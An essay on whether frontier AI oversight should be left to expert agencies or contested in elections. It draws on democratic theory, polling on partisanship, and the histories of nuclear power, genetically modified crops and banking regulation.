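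Both camps use "out of politics" loosely. It can mean that the parties agree on a subject, that an agency decides it, or that hardly anyone hears about it. Independent central banks set interest rates in most rich democracies, and the parties mostly accept this, but rate changes still make the news. Elected leaders often make the final decisions about nuclear weapons, but voters see almost nothing of them. Those who want to keep AI out of politics are mostly arguing that an agency should decide, while many of their critics are objecting to secrecy.

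The case for keeping frontier AI out of party politics is that the technology is complex and changes quickly, while elections reward quick and symbolic measures. Once the parties take sides, the argument goes, people judge evidence by which party it helps. Stable rules administered by experts would therefore control AI better than elected politicians could.

### Complexity and speed

Most people know little about how AI works. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, offering a small payment for correct answers. Asked how language models such as ChatGPT work, 24% correctly chose prediction over a fixed set of rules or an intelligence that copies the human brain. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right about 33% of the time.

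People with this level of knowledge cannot check whether a laboratory study shows that a model helps someone build a weapon. But they can say how safe they want models to be, much as airline passengers can demand safe aircraft without understanding engines. Complexity is a good reason to leave the testing to specialists, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how safe models should be. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, so ignorance does not seem to drive the demand for rules.

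Experts get complex subjects wrong too. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) gave the example of the American decision to put several separately targeted warheads on each missile. Using common sense, critics correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would copy the idea and make arms control harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single-warhead missiles. Dahl also cited a review of forecasting research that found little benefit from expertise.

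A stronger argument for keeping frontier AI out of party politics is speed. Americans elect a Congress every two years, and developers release new models every few months, so an election cannot decide whether to release a particular model, though it can decide who writes the rule that later models must meet.

### What elections reward

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) argues that democracies should take some decisions away from elected politicians. He reasons that politicians who want re-election cannot be impartial about anything that affects their chances, which is why many countries let a commission draw electoral boundaries.

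Pettit's most vivid example is criminal sentencing. Even if lenient sentences work well overall, someone who received one will eventually commit a horrific crime, and a politician out of power can gain by denouncing the whole system. In the 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush did this to Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts over a crime that a prisoner named Willie Horton had committed while on leave under a state program. Massachusetts had less crime than many other states, but that did not protect Dukakis. Pettit would hand sentencing guidelines to a commission of experts and members of the public. Parliament could overrule the commission but would not direct it, which he calls "hands-off" control.

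Frontier AI could easily produce a case like Horton's. If an agency approves 50 models and one of them helps a murderer, an opponent can build a campaign on that case. Legislators may then write a law aimed at that crime and ignore larger dangers.

Pettit also worries about questions that invite people to take a moral stand. If a candidate asks whether machines should be able to escape human control, nearly everyone will say no, and a law requiring an off switch expresses that answer well. But a campaign would spend little time on whether the switch would work on a model that someone had already copied.

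The political scientist Deborah Mabbett makes a related argument about Britain in her *Political Quarterly* article *In Defence of Quiet Politics*. She says public attention is too brief to produce good policy. Governments respond to an outcry with half-baked measures, or they set up a long inquiry and wait for the next scandal. She disputes Culpepper's view that obscurity helps business, arguing that much useful policy work happens where the public isn't looking and vested interests are weak or harmless.

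Her main example is housing for older people. Think tanks and parliamentary groups worked on it for over a decade, an official taskforce reported in November 2024, and most of its ideas were uncontroversial. But nothing came of the work, which makes it an awkward example for her case. Mabbett blames political turmoil, including seven prime ministers in ten years, but ministers may also have failed to act on the reports because no voter would punish them for it. Housing developers also wanted some regulation, to make buyers trust their market, whereas most AI developers would rather avoid licenses.

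Events in 2026 partly support Pettit and Mabbett. Once voters grew angry about data centers, governors ordered bans and pauses within months. But low public attention did not prevent haste on frontier models. The most abrupt measure on them, the export letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models, came from appointed officials when few voters were following the subject.

Pettit's remedy for lobbying also differs from his remedy for popular passion. Where a few people stand to lose a lot and everyone else stands to gain a little, he suggests a deliberative opinion poll, in which perhaps 300 randomly chosen citizens study and discuss a question before pollsters ask their views. Frontier AI fits this description because a few developers would bear most of the cost of a licensing law.

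### Judging evidence by party

Climate change is the usual warning about what happens when parties take sides. In his 1988 campaign, the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias* (Carpenter and Cruz, 2026) reports that American concern about climate change has since grown mainly among Democrats, while Republican concern has stayed largely flat. Policy also became unstable. In 2022 Congress passed the country's largest climate law without a single Republican vote. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits, in the same budget law from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Still, one party cared enough about climate change to pass a law, and neither party has done that for frontier AI in Congress.

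Americans of both parties want similar things from AI policy but judge the people in charge very differently. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of President Trump's handling of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a 65-point gap that was the smallest on any issue in the survey.

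Trust in regulators seems to depend on who is president. In February 2026, Democrats were for the first time more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Opinions of AI companies have also diverged by party. The Washington Times reported that the two parties' supporters viewed the companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats had almost no favorable view of them by 2026.

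Voters have not settled on which party handles AI better. A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small edge, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.

### What experiments on party loyalty found

Of the experiments on whether party loyalty changes how people respond to evidence, the closest to AI policy is a recent one by Battiston and colleagues. They showed some respondents an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement on AI and automation by an invented politician. Respondents then said whether they would sign one of three matching petitions. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 percentage points less likely to sign any petition, and the pessimistic statement had no clear effect.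 The statements mostly weakened the views people already held, and those who still wanted to sign moved toward the balanced petition.

In the study, political talk about AI reduced polarization overall, but increased it among people over 65 and people who were neither working nor in education. The effects on policy views had disappeared when researchers resurveyed some respondents about two months later. The study is only a partial test, because the statements were about the economy and the politician had no party. It suggests that hearing politicians discuss AI does not divide people overall, but it cannot show what happens when people know the politician's party.

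Other experiments did mention parties. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive with those who first read a short message saying that it was biased against their party. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments on party cues, which are signals of where a party stands. Giving people information about the policy itself reduced the influence of cues, but getting them to think harder made no difference. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views, although earlier experiments with invented material had commonly found strong effects.

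The most relevant result for an AI regulator comes from Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), who studied support for spraying citrus crops with antibiotics. The US Environmental Protection Agency had defended the spraying under both Trump and Biden, so the researchers could truthfully tell people that it happened under either president while keeping the scientific arguments the same. Among 5,566 people, support was 26% lower when the president named was from the other party. A fall of that size would reduce support for a decision from 60% to about 44%, turning a majority into a minority.

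Corrections have the same problem. In the experiment reported in *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, people read misinformation about a new vaccine, and a correction made them less worried only when it came from a leader of their own party.

Party loyalty distorts how people read evidence, but most of the persuasion or support survived in the chatbot and citrus experiments. Burnitt and colleagues' result also weakens the case for leaving AI to an agency, because an agency made the citrus decision and people still judged it by the president's party. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment that varies who delivers a message about AI, on themes such as racial bias and automation. A version about licenses for frontier models, with and without party labels, would test the premise directly.

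### Whether parties will stay out of it

A party fight over AI may be impossible to prevent, even if it would be harmful. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines early state AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois and includes a survey of 129 state legislators. Between 2019 and 2022, members of both parties often worked together. No party owned the subject yet, industries facing disruption were open to compromise, and legislators listened to nonpartisan experts. In Idaho, a computer science professor played a key role in the debate over software that scores defendants before trial.

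Supporters of those bills also chose where to place them. A rule on algorithms in hiring or insurance can pass quietly, while the same rule in a debate about policing revives an old argument. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping". Supporters had fewer opportunities to do this as AI became tied to subjects already associated with particular parties, lobbying became better organized, and bills moved from studying a problem to restricting companies.

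The survey is weak evidence about legislators in general, since only about 2% of those invited took part. But the pattern fits the history of the FRONTIER Act, which began with equal numbers of sponsors from both parties and had no Republican backers after its revision. The pattern also suggests that keeping AI out of party politics takes constant work and gets harder as the rules get stricter. A coalition that gives up strong measures to avoid conflict may pass a bipartisan law that does little.

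### Whether expert rules are more stable

The conclusion that expert rules will be more stable depends on how well the law protects the experts. The American testing center has no law protecting it, and it has recently been in turmoil even though few voters have heard of it. The European AI Office has powers that the Commission and the member states cannot remove without the Parliament's agreement.

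Only a legislature can give an agency that protection, and legislators pass such laws when they expect to gain something. Supporters of quiet expert rule therefore need a political victory first, unless companies decide they want a strong regulator. These supporters could reasonably reply that one bipartisan vote is enough and the parties should then leave the agency alone.

Those who want to contest AI in elections argue that how much risk to accept is a value judgment, on which experts have no special authority. They also argue that drawing more people into a conflict helps the weaker side, that agencies without public backing are easy to weaken, and that people come to distrust governments that take choices out of elections.

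### Who may decide how much risk to accept

Americans disagree about acceptable risk even when they agree about the danger. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk and perhaps fall behind as a result, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Better measurements would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much safety is worth giving up for an advantage over China.

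Dahl argued that experts have no better answer to such questions than anyone else. He was replying to the idea of guardianship, dating back to Plato, that the people best qualified to govern should do so without popular control. Guardians would need to know what is right, know how to achieve it, and care about the public good more than their own. Dahl found moral questions even in nuclear weapons policy, which looks like the best case for guardianship because few subjects are so technical and none has worse consequences. These questions arose at every stage, and included how large a risk of war deterrence can justify. Weapons specialists had no training in them, and he thought their work might even dull their moral sense.

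He used a puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show the difficulty. In it, a flu epidemic will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain program. When the first program is instead described as one under which 400 people will die, most people choose the gamble, although only the wording has changed, and sophisticated respondents are as inconsistent as everyone else.

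Dahl then imagined two defense strategies. One has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war forever, but if war comes, nearly every American dies. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. He argued that this choice has no expert answer.

The puzzle also counts against letting voters decide, since a campaign could win their approval just by choosing the wording. The remaining argument for voters is equality. If nobody has superior moral judgment, the people who bear the risk have at least as good a claim to decide as the people who measured it. A legislature that debated in public would probably also hear both versions of the question.

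Dahl's conclusion allows for expert agencies. He distinguished delegation from guardianship because citizens can take back a power they have delegated, whereas people under guardians would need a revolution. Dahl and Pettit both borrowed Georges Clemenceau's saying that war is too important to leave to the generals. Dahl concluded from it that the public should govern its experts, while Pettit concluded that democracy is too important to leave to politicians.

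Dahl defended democracy partly because people learn from their mistakes, as they would not if guardians decided for them. This argument works badly for frontier AI, because voters can learn from a bad tax but not from a catastrophe that kills most of them. They could learn only from near misses, such as the 2026 break-ins, which most voters had not heard of.

### Widening the fight

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on who joins it. People who are winning in private want to keep the matter private, while the losers have a reason to bring in outsiders. He therefore expected businesses to prefer dealing with officials out of public view.

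Bringing the public into a dispute helps the weaker side only if the public agrees with it. Suppose ten people in a closed meeting discuss testing rules, and eight of them side with the developers. If 100 members of the public join and 65 of them favor strict tests, the strict side wins by 67 to 43. If the newcomers split the other way, the developers win by 73 to 37, and their margin grows from 6 votes to 36.

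Whether the public would side with supporters of oversight on frontier AI depends on the question. Large majorities support independent tests, so a fight over testing would probably help those supporters. The Politico poll suggests the two sides would be evenly matched in a fight over falling behind China. The clearest example in Schattschneider's favor is the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously after state officials and advocates joined the fight.

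Schattschneider also warned that people who join a fight can change what it is about. That happened in 2026, when the public joined the argument about AI and turned it into one about electricity bills and land. Towns gained some control over data centers, but oversight of the models in them did not change.

### Public backing and agencies

An agency with few political allies is easy to weaken, which is why the American testing center has a budget of only $10 million. Public approval has not helped. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that people in both parties strongly supported a federal AI agency and a government-designed test, but politicians can ignore that support as long as nobody votes on the issue.

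Europe offers some evidence that AI oversight can be strengthened without becoming an electoral issue. The AI Office gained strong powers over general-purpose models although hardly any Europeans voted on AI. But European governments also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems with little public notice, so enacting the rules did not protect all of them from delay.

Public backing can also come mostly from one party's voters, and an agency with that kind of support faces a hostile government whenever the other party wins. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after the Republican Party had campaigned against it. Agencies probably do need public backing, but that is a reason for a partisan fight over AI only if both parties' voters would defend the agency afterward.

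### Distrust and blind deference

The Irish political scientist Peter Mair argued in *Ruling the Void* (2013) that Western parties had withdrawn from ordinary social life into government while citizens withdrew from parties. Governments also handed more decisions to courts, central banks and the European Union. Mair thought voters who could not oppose a policy in an election would end up opposing the system that made it. He saw this in Europe, where people who could not vote out EU policymakers turned against the EU itself.

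Mair's account does not prove that delegation causes distrust, since trust could fall for many reasons and governments might hand over decisions because voters already distrust politicians. American opinion on AI even suggests the opposite, since Americans most trust independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate it, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Battiston and colleagues nevertheless share some of Mair's concern. They found that 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and they fear that parties' failure to respond will discourage people from taking part in politics.

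The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes an objection that does not depend on levels of trust. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she accepts that everyone has to rely on experts but rejects blind deference, which means obeying decisions that people can neither check nor influence and have no reason to think they would agree with on reflection. She also objects to blind deference to randomly chosen citizens, which is a problem for Pettit's deliberative polls, because 300 people learn about the subject and everyone else must take their word for it. Lafont adds that such shortcuts often fail in practice, because people who have not been persuaded may not go along with the result.

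Pettit's theory offers a partial answer. He thinks democracy needs both elections and ways for people to contest decisions, through courts, ombudsmen and public consultations. He compares citizens to newspaper editors, who do not write the articles but can reject them, which makes the writers more careful. On this view, an agency can be democratic without elected members if people can challenge what it does.

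The White House finalized its framework for testing frontier models in the summer but did not release it. Outsiders cannot contest decisions they cannot see, so Pettit has as much reason to object to this secrecy as Lafont.

Pettit also thinks elections should find policies that the public's shared reasons support and the government has overlooked. Independent testing of frontier models looks like such a policy, since more than eight in ten Americans support it and no federal law requires it. On his view, there is a good case for campaigning on whether to have strong oversight at all, and then for keeping candidates out of decisions about individual releases.

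### A correct decision that nobody hears about

Suppose an agency correctly judges that a new model has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a tenth of the population, and that it will make the average person $1,000 better off. Each person's risk of dying is then 1 in 500,000. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the cost of that risk at about $26 a person. By this reckoning, the agency should allow the release, because the benefit is far larger than the cost.

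The calculation treats 34 million deaths in one disaster as if they were 34 million separate accidents. Many people think the disaster would be far worse, because it could also destroy the society that the survivors live in. Anyone who counts a death in the disaster as more than about 38 times as bad as an ordinary accidental death should refuse the release, since 38 times $26 is close to $1,000. Testing the model can't determine the right multiple. The gains may also be uneven. If half the population gains $2,000 each and the rest gain nothing, the average is still $1,000, but 170 million people would bear the risk for no benefit.

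The agency should be believed on the risk and the money, but people who answer to voters should decide the multiple and how the gains are divided. Under Tucker's principles, a legislature would set the limit on risk in advance and the agency would apply it to each model. This would meet much of Pettit's concern, because politicians would choose the limit before knowing which company it would hurt. It would also satisfy Dahl, because the legislature could take the power back.

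Now suppose that the agency allows the release and tells nobody. The disaster will almost certainly never happen, so people will be richer and will notice nothing wrong. But those who would have refused the gamble will have lost the chance to say so. The thought experiment stipulates that the agency is right, but people outside it would have no way of knowing that, because an agency misled by a developer would also approve the model, and probably no disaster would follow then either.

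The risk from secret approvals also adds up. If the agency approved 20 such models a year, the chance of a disaster would be about 1 in 2,500 each year and about 1% over 25 years. A voter who would accept the first model might well refuse the whole series, but nobody would have asked them. And if a journalist revealed the practice, people would have reason to doubt everything else the agency had told them.

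Some people would object even if the agency were always right. Patchen Markell argued against Pettit in *The Insufficiency of Non-Domination* (2008) that protection from arbitrary power is not enough, because people also have an interest in taking part in what shapes their lives.

Nuclear weapons show how long an issue can stay out of electoral politics. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, small groups of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts make day-to-day policy in every nuclear-armed state, and only France and the United States publish how many warheads they have. Dahl wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* adds that no single country can govern such weapons democratically, since people elsewhere would suffer from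 their use but have no vote. The same is true of an AI model that could cause a disaster abroad, and telling American voters about it would not help the people at risk there.

Publicity could also mislead voters. If a candidate campaigned on the 34 million deaths and left out the odds, voters might reject a model that most of them would accept after an hour's discussion. In this example, that mistake would cost $340 billion.

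### Control or noise

Few people in this debate want voters to evaluate laboratory tests or officials to set the acceptable level of risk in secret. Much of the remaining disagreement is about two factual questions. One is whether public attention produces control over AI or only noise, and the other is whether an agency that voters ignore will stay independent.

| | A quiet agency stays independent | A quiet agency drifts toward the president or the industry |
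|---|---|---|
| **Attention produces control** | Either approach can work, so the choice depends on how much one values participation | Contest AI in elections |
| **Attention produces noise** | Keep AI out of elections | Neither approach works, and safety depends on courts, published evidence and rival companies |

The evidence from 2026 on the effects of public attention is mixed. Voters' anger over data centers changed what politicians did, though some of the responses were crude. Attention to the break-ins led to stronger bills on frontier models but no law. Tappin and Mckay's experiments suggest that information about a policy weakens the pull of party, so an advertisement that explained what a license requires might divide voters less than one that only named the party behind it.

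The American evidence on independence is fairly discouraging. The president moved the testing center closer to the White House with little public attention, and no election prevented it. The European AI Office has a better legal position, but it has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, which is too short a time to judge its independence.

In the United States, people who want to keep frontier AI out of elections still have to explain what would stop a president from redirecting the agency when no voter would mind. Those who want to make it an electoral issue face the risk that only one party's voters would defend the agency, which would then be safe only while that party governed.

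## What nuclear power, genetically modified crops and banking show

Nobody yet knows whether public attention to AI will lead to control or only to argument, or whether an AI agency that gets little attention will stay independent. Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and banking have longer records, and specialists ran each of them for years before the public took much interest. For each, we can ask how long that period lasted, what ended it, what happened to the rules afterward, and whether elected politicians gained control.

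These three cases probably make expert control look worse than it usually is, because subjects that experts have handled quietly and well leave little conflict for historians to write about.

### One agency to promote and regulate reactors

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, mostly because it feared losing technological leadership to other countries, above all the Soviet Union. The 1954 act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making weapons, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these duties were incompatible and that the AEC gave safety lower priority than the other two. In 1955 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

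For about fifteen years, nuclear power was left largely to experts. In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities build an experimental type of reactor near Detroit despite the reservations of its own safety advisers. Ten years later, part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. Congress supervised the AEC through a single committee, which mostly wanted reactors built faster. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes the utilities, the AEC and this committee as an alliance whose members all had an interest in keeping things as they were.

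Utilities ordered 72 reactors between 1965 and 1968, many of them four or five times as large as any in operation. From 1965 to 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had nearly five times as many cases.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the leak without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licensing, and the commission's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor.

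### How nuclear power became a public issue

Americans' concern about nuclear power began with fear of radiation from weapons-test fallout in the 1950s. Protests in 1963 and 1964 helped stop plants planned for New York City and the California coast. Later in the decade, environmentalists complained that warm water from nuclear plants was harming fish. This local nuisance drew people into a larger argument, as data centers did in 2026.

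The turning point was a court ruling in July 1971. In a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, federal judges ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law by leaving most of the review to others. Benson found that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average. Applications pending at the time took 40 months, and later ones took 33. Reviews had already been getting longer, so the ruling explains only part of the increase.

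In a 1979 study that Benson summarizes, the economist Linda Cohen found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections that opponents raised in licensing hearings. But permits took about 11 months longer when the objections concerned accidents. Cohen attributed most of the delay to the regulators' own uncertainty about safety, which suggests that the opponents were raising questions the experts had not settled.

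Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Critics had long objected that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but Nixon asked for a new agency partly because he wanted faster licensing after the oil embargo. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had been friendly to the AEC. The split lasted, and *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the NRC and the Department of Energy both survived efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

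Voters were less willing than activists to restrict nuclear power. Ballotpedia's *Nuclear energy ballot measures* lists seven state measures to restrict it in 1976, all of which failed. California's lost by two to one, according to *Fallout From the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). Voters in several states later approved limits on new plants, but those in Maine, Massachusetts and Oregon rejected attempts to stop existing ones. Sacramento voters, however, closed their public utility's reactor in 1989.

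### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. About 144,000 people left the area, although very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then tightened operator training, put at least two resident inspectors at each plant and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles.

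The U.S. nuclear industry was already in decline before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people think ended reactor construction in the country. Utilities ordered no plants after 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998). Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and construction costs had soared. The trade magazine POWER counts 100 units delayed or canceled by 1983, nearly 45% of the capacity ordered. The NRC still granted full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors in the decade after the accident.

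Closer scrutiny may have made the plants safer. Benson found that a 1% longer review for an operating license was associated with 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents once the reactor was running. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the review time would be associated with about a quarter fewer incidents. Benson warns that the data cannot show that longer reviews caused the difference. Longer reviews may also have contributed to the rise in plant costs. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, licensed in 1960, took four years from application to license and cost $39 million. Seabrook in New Hampshire, licensed in 1990, took 17 years and cost more than $6 billion, about five times as much per unit of capacity after inflation.

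Elected politicians gained some control over nuclear power, especially in the states. New York refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate the finished reactor. But courts and licensing hearings did more than elections to change how the federal government regulated reactors.

The separation of promotion from safety has weakened since, with little attention from voters. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. A month later he fired one of its commissioners. In October 2026 the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order, which lets companies support license applications with data from government demonstration reactors. The agency received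 136 distinct comments, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). By comparison, the AEC's hearings on emergency cooling, which began in 1972, filled more than 22,000 pages.

The change came from Congress as well as the president. Congress had already called for more efficient licensing in a 2024 law (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Applicants must still meet all the NRC's safety requirements, and the new rule may be sensible. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued at an energy conference that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026).

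### Germany's path to closing its reactors

In Germany, opponents of nuclear power founded the Greens in 1980, after years of protests against new plants, and the party entered parliament in 1983, according to DW's *Germany's love-hate relationship with nuclear*. It had won only 5.6% of the vote, but Germany's voting system gives seats to any party that passes 5%.

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Germany's Social Democrats then turned against nuclear power, and their 1998 coalition agreement with the Greens included an exit from it. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, the government negotiated a gradual phase-out with the energy companies in 2000, and a 2002 law capped the electricity each plant could still produce.

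Germany's center-right government extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants in 2010 but reversed itself within months, after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. Parliament voted for the final phase-out on June 30, 2011. The last three reactors closed on April 15, 2023, according to the federal nuclear waste office, BASE. They had run a few months longer than planned because of the energy crisis. DW's *Germany and nuclear power* recounts how the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats fought over that extension until Chancellor Olaf Scholz imposed a decision.

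Germany's nuclear exit is the clearest case of voters controlling a technology through elections. Germans who wanted an exit could vote for the Greens, and later for a larger party that had adopted the same position. In the United States, 78% of people opposed building more reactors in a May 1986 poll, after Chernobyl, but neither large party made an exit its policy.

However, the agreement to close the plants came 18 years after the Greens were founded, and closing them may have been a mistake. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that replacing the reactors closed after Fukushima cost billions of euros a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of their output. The government also agreed in 2021 to pay the energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

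### Genetically modified crops in Europe

GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, for example so that the plants kill insects that eat them. Under a European Union law of 1990, officials assessed each crop's risks, and the European Commission could approve a crop even without most governments' support. The Commission approved an insect-resistant maize that way in January 1997.

Experts kept control of GM crop policy in Europe for less than a decade, and they lost it without any accident involving a GM crop. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Later that year, ships brought the first American GM soybeans to Europe, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary ones. By then, many Europeans no longer trusted what officials said about food.

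The Commission approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would block further approvals. An article in The Conversation dates this de facto moratorium from 1999 to 2003. The World Trade Organization later condemned the delay in that period as undue, after complaints by the United States, Canada and Argentina. Meanwhile, the EU set up a food safety agency separate from the Commission and required labels on food containing GM ingredients.

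The deadlock continued over another maize, which its developer had submitted for approval in 2001. In 2013 an EU court faulted the Commission for delaying its decision. Early the next year, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize and five supported it, but under the EU's weighted voting the 19 did not have enough votes to block it. The Commission could have approved it over their objections, but never did.

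The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) let national governments opt out of growing genetically modified crops. The food safety agency still assesses a crop's risks for the whole EU, but a government can ask the company to leave its territory out of the approval. If the company refuses, the government can ban cultivation for reasons such as farming policy or land use. Before this, a government that wanted a ban had to claim new scientific evidence of harm, and the agency had found several such bans unjustified.

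Nineteen EU countries opted out of growing GM crops in all or part of their territory, according to World Grain. None of the five countries that were growing GM maize did, so the law allowing opt-outs changed almost nothing about what farmers planted. Germany asked companies to exclude the whole country from cultivation and they did not object, as BVL's *National prohibitions* explains.

National governments therefore gained control. The law also separated two questions that the earlier fights had confused, so scientists judge whether a crop is dangerous and elected governments decide whether farmers may grow it. The drawback is that farmers in most of the EU cannot use crops that the EU's own experts consider safe.

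### The quieter American course

The United States decided in 1986 that existing laws were enough for GM crops and divided oversight among three agencies. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said companies could consult it voluntarily before selling most GM foods. Farmers now plant GM varieties on more than 90% of the country's corn, soybean and cotton land. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that these foods were less safe to eat than non-GM foods, so experts seem to have reached a sound answer on that point without much public involvement.

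Labeling of genetically modified food caused more conflict. In 2012 Californians narrowly rejected mandatory labeling after opponents spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters. Vermont's labeling law took effect on July 1, 2016. Four weeks later President Obama signed a law that overrode it with a national standard, which let companies provide the information through a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

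The food industry wanted one national rule, as AI companies do now. Congress passed one that was weaker than Vermont's labeling law, although polls had long found that large majorities of Americans wanted labels. The American approach produced stable rules over which voters had little influence.

### Banking before 2008

A committee of central bankers and supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, has set the main international standards for banks since the 1980s. The most important standards concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 rules required capital equal to 8% of a bank's assets, with each type of asset weighted by its risk. Home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so a bank with $100 billion of mortgages needed $4 billion of capital.

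In 2004 the committee agreed to let large banks calculate the weights with their own statistical models. If a bank's model put the weight of its mortgages at 15%, the bank would need only $1.2 billion in capital. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the banks built them and knew far more about them.

Britain's financial regulator approved the risk models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in June 2007. The next month the bank raised its dividend by 30%, partly because it now needed less capital. In September its customers lined up in the streets to withdraw their money.

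American lawmakers had also left much of finance alone. In December 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from federal oversight as part of a very large spending bill. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan. Few voters followed the change, and the specialists who did were mostly bankers or their regulators.

### Banking after the crisis

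The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, seven weeks before a presidential election. Voters could trace what happened next much more easily than they can trace the effects of a weak testing rule. On September 29 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the banks by 228 to 205, and four days later it approved a revised version. Anyone could look up how their representative voted. Unemployment reached 10% the following year.

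President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010. Only six Republicans in Congress had voted for the final bill. The law created a consumer protection agency, required annual tests of whether large banks could survive a recession, and limited banks' trading for their own profit, a provision known as the Volcker Rule.

The act left most of the details to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 rules that the act required, and five years later the agencies had finished fewer than two-thirds of them. They took until December 2013 to complete the Volcker Rule. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec examined the agencies' meetings about that rule in the first 15 months and found that about 93% were with financial companies, their trade groups or their law firms. Thousands of citizens wrote in, but nearly all sent form letters, which gave regulators little guidance on how to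 draft the rule.

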